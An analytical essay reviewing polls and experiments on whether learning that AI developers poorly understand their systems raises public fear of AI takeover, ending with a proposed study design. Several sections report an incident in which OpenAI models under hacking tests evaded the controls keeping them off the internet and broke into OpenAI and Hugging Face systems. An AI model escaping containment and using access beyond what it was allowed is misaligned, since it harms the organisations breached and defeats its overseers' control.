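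People might have different reasons for worrying that companies aren't doing enough. If a car's brakes keep failing, the manufacturer may know why and have decided that a recall would cost too much, or its engineers may have looked for the fault and been unable to find it. In both cases, customers could fairly say that the company hadn't done enough to prevent harm. A large fine might persuade a company that knew the cause to fix the brakes, but engineers who couldn't find the fault still wouldn't know what to fix.

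Ruthenis's argument is about companies like the one with the baffled engineers. The polls are mostly evidence that people think AI companies are greedy. In a May 2026 poll about the companies' motives, 78% thought they wanted more power (CBS News, 2026). Respondents were not wholly hostile, since 68% also thought the companies wanted to make tasks easier for people. At least 46% must therefore have believed both.

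A Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had "not so much" trust. The question didn't specify what people would be trusting these leaders to do, so respondents may have doubted their honesty, their judgement or their ability to control what they build.

There is some experimental evidence that motives matter. Zhao and colleagues found that people became more suspicious of an app when told that it served a company's interests rather than its users'. The experiments concerned shopping and banking, and the measure of suspicion included plots by humans, so they don't show that distrust of companies makes people fear a takeover. The researchers did not run a comparable experiment that changed what people thought developers understood.

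Support for regulation also doesn't show whether people think AI companies hide known dangers or can't find them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed down development. People who think companies hide dangers would want an outside inspector. People who think companies can't find the dangers might want one too, although they would have reason to wonder whether the inspector would do any better.

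One answer option in the poll comes closer to expressing doubt that developers understand their systems. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. The first option could imply that nobody yet knows how to evaluate these systems, but respondents may have taken it to mean that companies should wait for a safety check, as they would for a new medicine.

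Pollsters could separate beliefs about AI companies' understanding from beliefs about their honesty by asking two questions. The first is "If an AI company's newest system were dangerous, would the company be able to tell?" and the second is "If the company could tell, would it warn the public?" Carla, who thinks the engineers understand their product and are lying about its faults, would answer yes and then no. Another person might answer no and then yes, believing that the engineers are decent and would warn everyone if they knew. Both might be equally worried about AI, but only Carla would change her mind if she learned that the engineers don't understand their systems.

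### Why the rise in concern has no single explanation

Some measures of concern have risen a good deal. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Pollsters haven't shown that this rise happened because people learned how little developers understand their systems, or because they lost faith in the companies. The polls didn't track beliefs about developers' understanding, and questions about trust in the companies' leaders are too vague to measure those beliefs.

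The timing doesn't point to one cause either. The 11-point rise came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, after months of alarming news, the figure had hardly changed, at 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be chance. Both questions are about AI's effects in general. Fear of a takeover may have risen much more without affecting the answers, since a person can expect AI to be useful until it becomes dangerous.

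Fear has probably grown, but the available figures don't show by how much. In 2023, 51.5% were concerned about the end of the human race, and in 2026, 73% were concerned about human survival. The 2026 survey, by Quinnipiac, asked whether future AI systems could "potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than AI actually ending the human race.

Politics explains some changes better than either belief about the companies does. Rutgers researchers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and summer 2026, remaining at 46%. But it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If Americans in general had been learning that developers don't understand their systems, confidence should have fallen in both parties. A likelier reason is that people were responding to President Trump's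 support for fast AI development.

In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% compared with 29%). This gap seems too large to come mainly from different views of what engineers know about neural networks.

Differences by age weakly support Ruthenis's view. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the pace of AI development, and Searchlight had found that the youngest adults were the most likely to know that AI learns from text. Young people may be more worried because they know that nobody wrote the rules, but they may also be more worried about finding a job, since they are at the start of their careers.

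Too much else changed at the same time. AI systems became more capable, companies spent enormous sums on data centres that annoyed nearby residents, and candidates argued about AI before the midterm elections. Leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. People could have taken these calls as an admission that the companies don't know what they are doing, as a sign that the companies are more responsible than they seemed, or as advertising.

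A single event can also increase both distrust and doubt. After reading about the attack on Hugging Face, one person might conclude that OpenAI was careless, and another that its engineers couldn't predict what their agents would do. Both would then tell a pollster that they were more concerned, and probably that the company wasn't doing enough.

Researchers could learn more by asking the same people separate questions about developers' understanding and honesty every few months, along with a question about takeover. They could then see which belief changed before a person's fear rose. Even this might not settle the matter, because fear can also come first. Someone frightened of AI for other reasons, such as a film or a friend's lost job, may find it easier to believe that its developers don't understand it.

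## Experiments with arguments, messages and public events

Several groups have tested arguments, articles, talks and campaign messages about AI risk, and some of these included the point that developers understand little about their own systems. But no one seems to have published an experiment that gave this information to a random half of the participants and then measured their fear of an AI takeover.

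### Ten arguments and one about music

The most direct test used the "powerful black boxes" argument, one of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk collected by Katja Grace and Nathan Young. In 2024 they tried all ten on the American public to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their four polls, which included about 570 people in all, 500 of them in the main poll.

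Participants first gave their p(doom), assuming that humanity develops very advanced AI. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. Some read a control text instead. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer as before. Excluding the control, p(doom) rose by about 1.3 points on average, a small change that may be due to chance. Among 500 people, those percentages mean about 100 went up and 75 went down. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

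The black-boxes argument, that powerful technology nobody understands could have catastrophic side effects, was among the least effective at raising p(doom). The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI gives people tools that could cause a catastrophe or makes everything happen too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents were the next most effective.

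On its face, this is bad news for Ruthenis, but the ranking is weak evidence. With eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one. Suppose the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 15 points. Then the standard error of the average change for one argument is

15 / √45 ≈ 2.2 points.

An argument that seemed to raise p(doom) by 1 point could have lowered it by 3 or raised it by 5. If all ten arguments worked equally well, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the best and the worst. The 15-point figure is an assumption, but Grace and Young published the raw answers, so other researchers could replace it with the true one.

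The ranking probably isn't pure noise, because it roughly matched the researchers' own opinion of the arguments. They had considered black boxes, the control and two others among the weakest, and all four did badly. The result therefore deserves slightly more weight than its standard error alone would justify.

The poll also didn't record what people already believed about developers. Anyone who already thought that developers don't understand AI would have had little reason to change their answer in response to the black-boxes argument. In the invented example earlier, a successful campaign raised average concern by 3 points. With the same 15-point spread, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of that size between an argument and a control, almost nine times as many as AI Impacts had.

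The control text, about AI changing music, had the third-highest rating for how compelling it was, even though it was third worst at raising p(doom). Participants may have been agreeing that AI will change music, which has nothing to do with extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. Campaigners who choose a message by asking people whether they find it convincing could therefore choose one that doesn't raise p(doom).

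### Counterarguments and sliders

The first poll also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the participants who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 times. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

These were separate small polls, so something else may have differed between them. Still, the result matters for anyone who wants to use the black-boxes argument in politics, because opponents will answer it. They could use either of the objections that Grace and colleagues raised themselves, for example. Testing a message on people who see only one side probably makes it look stronger than it would be in a real campaign.

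The answer format also affected the results. People typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. Those with buttons gave much lower answers before they had read anything. Young suspected that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A 1.3-point change is hard to interpret when the answer format can shift answers by more than that.

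The worst argument was the one from expert opinion, that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out a likely reason. Participants' p(doom) averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so most of them probably took the experts to be less worried than they were themselves. The argument may have informed participants and still lowered the average. A message about developer understanding could fail in a similar way, because someone who thinks developers understand nothing might be reassured to learn that they understand some things.

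### An article about what nobody knows

An experiment designed to answer a different question offers a better clue. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a chatbot "thinks", changes what people believe. Critics often complain that journalists mislead the public with such language. The researchers, academics mostly at New York University, took no position on whether it is appropriate.

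The researchers recruited Americans online and randomly gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, either about large language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest products and films. Each set came in two versions, one with human-like language and one without. A smaller fifth group read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, a set of articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. After dropping people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants.

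The human-like language made little or no difference. People read that nobody fully understands either how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or, in the other version, "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the answers about losing control of AI were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had a meaningful one. A campaigner telling people that developers don't understand AI can probably use either phrase.

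The comparison between language models and recommendation systems is more relevant to Ruthenis's argument. The articles about language models included a magazine feature on the fact that nobody knows exactly how these models work, while the articles about recommendation systems included nothing similar. Hou and colleagues published each group of readers' average agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about humans losing control of AI, but they didn't compare the two groups directly.

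| Reading | People | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Doomsday packet | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

The researchers used different statements before and after the reading, so the fall in every group's average doesn't show that reading about AI made people less worried. The first statements were easy to agree with, such as that people may become too reliant on AI. The second set was more extreme, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The groups had almost the same averages before reading, so the useful comparison is between their averages afterward.

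People who had read about language models scored about 0.4 points higher than people who had read about recommendation systems. Judging by the published significance tests, this difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also almost two-thirds as large as the difference between people who had read the Doomsday packet and those who had read about recommendation systems. This result is the best experimental evidence so far that reading about developers' ignorance can make people more worried about losing control of AI.

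This is still far from proof. One of the three statements after the reading was that AI may increasingly act in ways "not fully understood by anyone". People who had just read that nobody fully understands language models would tend to agree, which would show only that they had taken in the reading. But this could explain the whole gap only if they scored that statement about 1.1 points higher than the recommendation readers did, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The data are public, so anyone could check the other two statements separately.

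The articles also differed in other ways. The feature about language models mentioned a hypothetical superintelligence "going rogue" and compared powerful AI to a very fast car with a shaky steering wheel. Another article announced a new model that was better at science and mathematics. A program that recommends films is also less frightening than one that can write and reason, however well its developers understand it.

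Readers of the articles on language models also became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points, while Doomsday readers became less positive, by 0.40. The researchers used the same wording for this question both times. So people may come to worry more about losing control of AI while thinking slightly better of it overall, perhaps because the articles also described what it can do. A poll limited to whether AI is good or bad for society would not have detected the increased worry.

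### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the book's case at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The researchers used the midpoint of each range. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

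| How much people had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and only two lowered them, so the experts' apparent decline may be chance. The pattern fits Ruthenis's argument, since experts would already know that developers don't fully understand their systems, but it fits any other argument in the talk equally well. Newcomers had also heard less about why an AI might seek power, or how quickly it might improve.

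The event doesn't show what effect the point about understanding had on its own, because everyone heard the whole case and Kestin's objections. Nobody asked the audience what they thought developers understood. There was also no comparison group that heard a different talk, or the same talk without the point about understanding.

Even as a test of the whole case, the event has problems, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. People who go to hear a talk with that title aren't typical, as their starting average of about 50% suggests. They may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average rise would look larger than it was. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so he had an interest in finding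 that the talk worked.

The effect of such arguments may not last. People who had already heard a great deal about them didn't arrive with significantly higher estimates than newcomers, as we would expect if each exposure permanently raised people's estimates. But newcomers who choose to spend an evening on human extinction may be unusually worried to begin with, which could hide a lasting effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later.

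### From warnings to an incident

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, looked for a case for AI safety rules that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The firm expected the best script to start with problems people already worry about, such as jobs, then introduce catastrophic risks, and only then ask for regulation.

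In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. National polls show that many people distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a warning from one of them may sound like a sales pitch.

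For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the developer was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the models to do it.

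Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering, and several brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The firm hadn't expected to need a real example to make catastrophe seem plausible.

That is useful for campaigners, but it is hard to say how much the story contributed, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which people liked much better, and added an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The references to films may have come from that admission. News about AI also continued between the rounds. The firm didn't publish scores or participant numbers, and focus groups are usually small.

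It is also unclear whether people were horrified by the engineers' failure to foresee the attack, which would support Ruthenis, or by the attack itself. Even the companies involved drew different lessons from it. OpenAI emphasised better safeguards, while Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Axios that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

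A simple change to the script could separate these reactions. Some groups would hear that the engineers couldn't explain why the models had done it, and others that the engineers had worked out the reasons afterwards. If both sets of groups were equally frightened, their fear would come mostly from the incident itself.

The dial tests also suggest that campaigners may not need to win this argument to get the rules they want. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People worried about scams or risks to children can support the same kill switch law as people who fear a takeover.

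### Fear and action

People can be persuaded of a risk without wanting to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Seismic Foundation or Blue State, wanted to learn how to mobilise the public so that politicians would regulate AI. They suspected in advance that talk of extinction wouldn't work.

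Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most age and political groups.

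Forcing people to choose between messages helps in deciding which to print on a leaflet, but it can't show whether any message changed what people believed. A parent might become more afraid of extinction after reading about it and still pick the message about children every time. A low rank also doesn't mean that a message has no effect, because some message has to rank last. With only three messages per theme, one odd message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about neutral.

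Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and caring most about things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. If people avoid thinking about extinction, a message about developer understanding might have an advantage because it doesn't mention death. But it also sounds abstract, and none of the six themes tested was about understanding, so the test can't show whether that advantage would outweigh the abstractness.

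Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found a similar preference for the concrete in a much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the headlines about catastrophe didn't make them neglect the immediate harms. So campaigners who talk about an AI takeover may not be taking attention away from jobs, even if jobs are what move people to act.

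Seismic found that extinction motivates people less than jobs do, while Engagious found that a real incident can make catastrophe believable. These results are compatible, since both suggest starting with something that has already happened. Ruthenis's suggested slogan, "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", describes a general condition and gives people nothing to picture. It might work better as an explanation of an incident than on its own, but nobody has tested both versions on similar groups.

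### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these tests measured what people believed about developers before and after, so none can show that a change in this belief caused a change in fear. An experiment that measured this would not be difficult or especially expensive.

Researchers would begin with the survey question suggested earlier, on how well the makers of chatbots, medicines and aeroplanes understand their products. Asking about several technologies would help hide the study's purpose. They would also ask participants how well they think they understand AI themselves, whether they trust AI companies, and how likely they think an AI takeover is.

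A week or two later, the researchers would randomly assign participants to read one of two short passages about AI, equal in length. One would accurately describe what developers do and don't understand about their models, and the other wouldn't mention understanding. Neither passage should mention superintelligence, a takeover or an attack by AI agents, which would cause the same problem as with the articles on language models. Field used a similar comparison in his survey of experts, some of whom read a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss extinction.

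Straight after reading, everyone would answer the question about developers again. They would then type their probability of a takeover as a number, since sliders and buttons affect the answers. The researchers would also ask about worries about jobs and privacy. If the passage raised those worries as much as fear of a takeover, it would probably just have made people gloomier about AI.

People who already knew that developers only partly understand their systems provide another check. If Ruthenis is right, the passage should hardly affect them, because they have no mistaken belief to correct. If they become just as worried as the people whose minds it changed, the passage must be working in some other way, perhaps by reminding them of something unpleasant.

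The researchers could then estimate how much changing this belief affects people's expectations of a takeover. Suppose the passage persuades an extra 30% of its readers that developers only partly understand their systems, and its readers' average estimate of the probability of a takeover is 3 percentage points higher than the other group's. Dividing 3 by 0.30 gives an average rise of 10 points among the people whose minds changed. The checks matter because this calculation is valid only if the passage affects the estimates solely through that belief.

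All participants would answer the same questions again about six weeks later, without rereading the passage. They might remember that developers don't understand AI but have got used to the idea and stopped worrying about it. Or they might forget it and go back to assuming that somebody understands AI. The two outcomes would call for different campaigns, because people would need a reminder only if they had forgotten.

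The follow-up largely determines how many participants the researchers need. If changes in people's answers again have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect an immediate difference of 3 points. If half the effect fades by the follow-up, detecting the remaining 1.5 points would take four times as many people, or about 1,570 per group. If a third of participants don't come back, the researchers would need to start with about 2,400 per group. The study would be large, but less than half the size of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

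With more money, the researchers could also give half of each group a short account of the Hugging Face incident. This would show whether learning about developers' ignorance frightens people more when they know that AI agents have already attacked a company. To detect a difference in effect as large as the basic effect itself, they would need about four times as many people again.

People with different expectations should design the study together, agree on what results would count against Ruthenis's view, and publish the wording and analysis plan before they collect any data. Someone who expects the passage to frighten people will be tempted to write a frightening one, and a sceptic may write one too dull to remember. If the passage clearly changed what people thought about developers but had no measurable effect on their fear, researchers with 2,400 people in each group could rule out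 an immediate average rise in fear of more than about 1 point.
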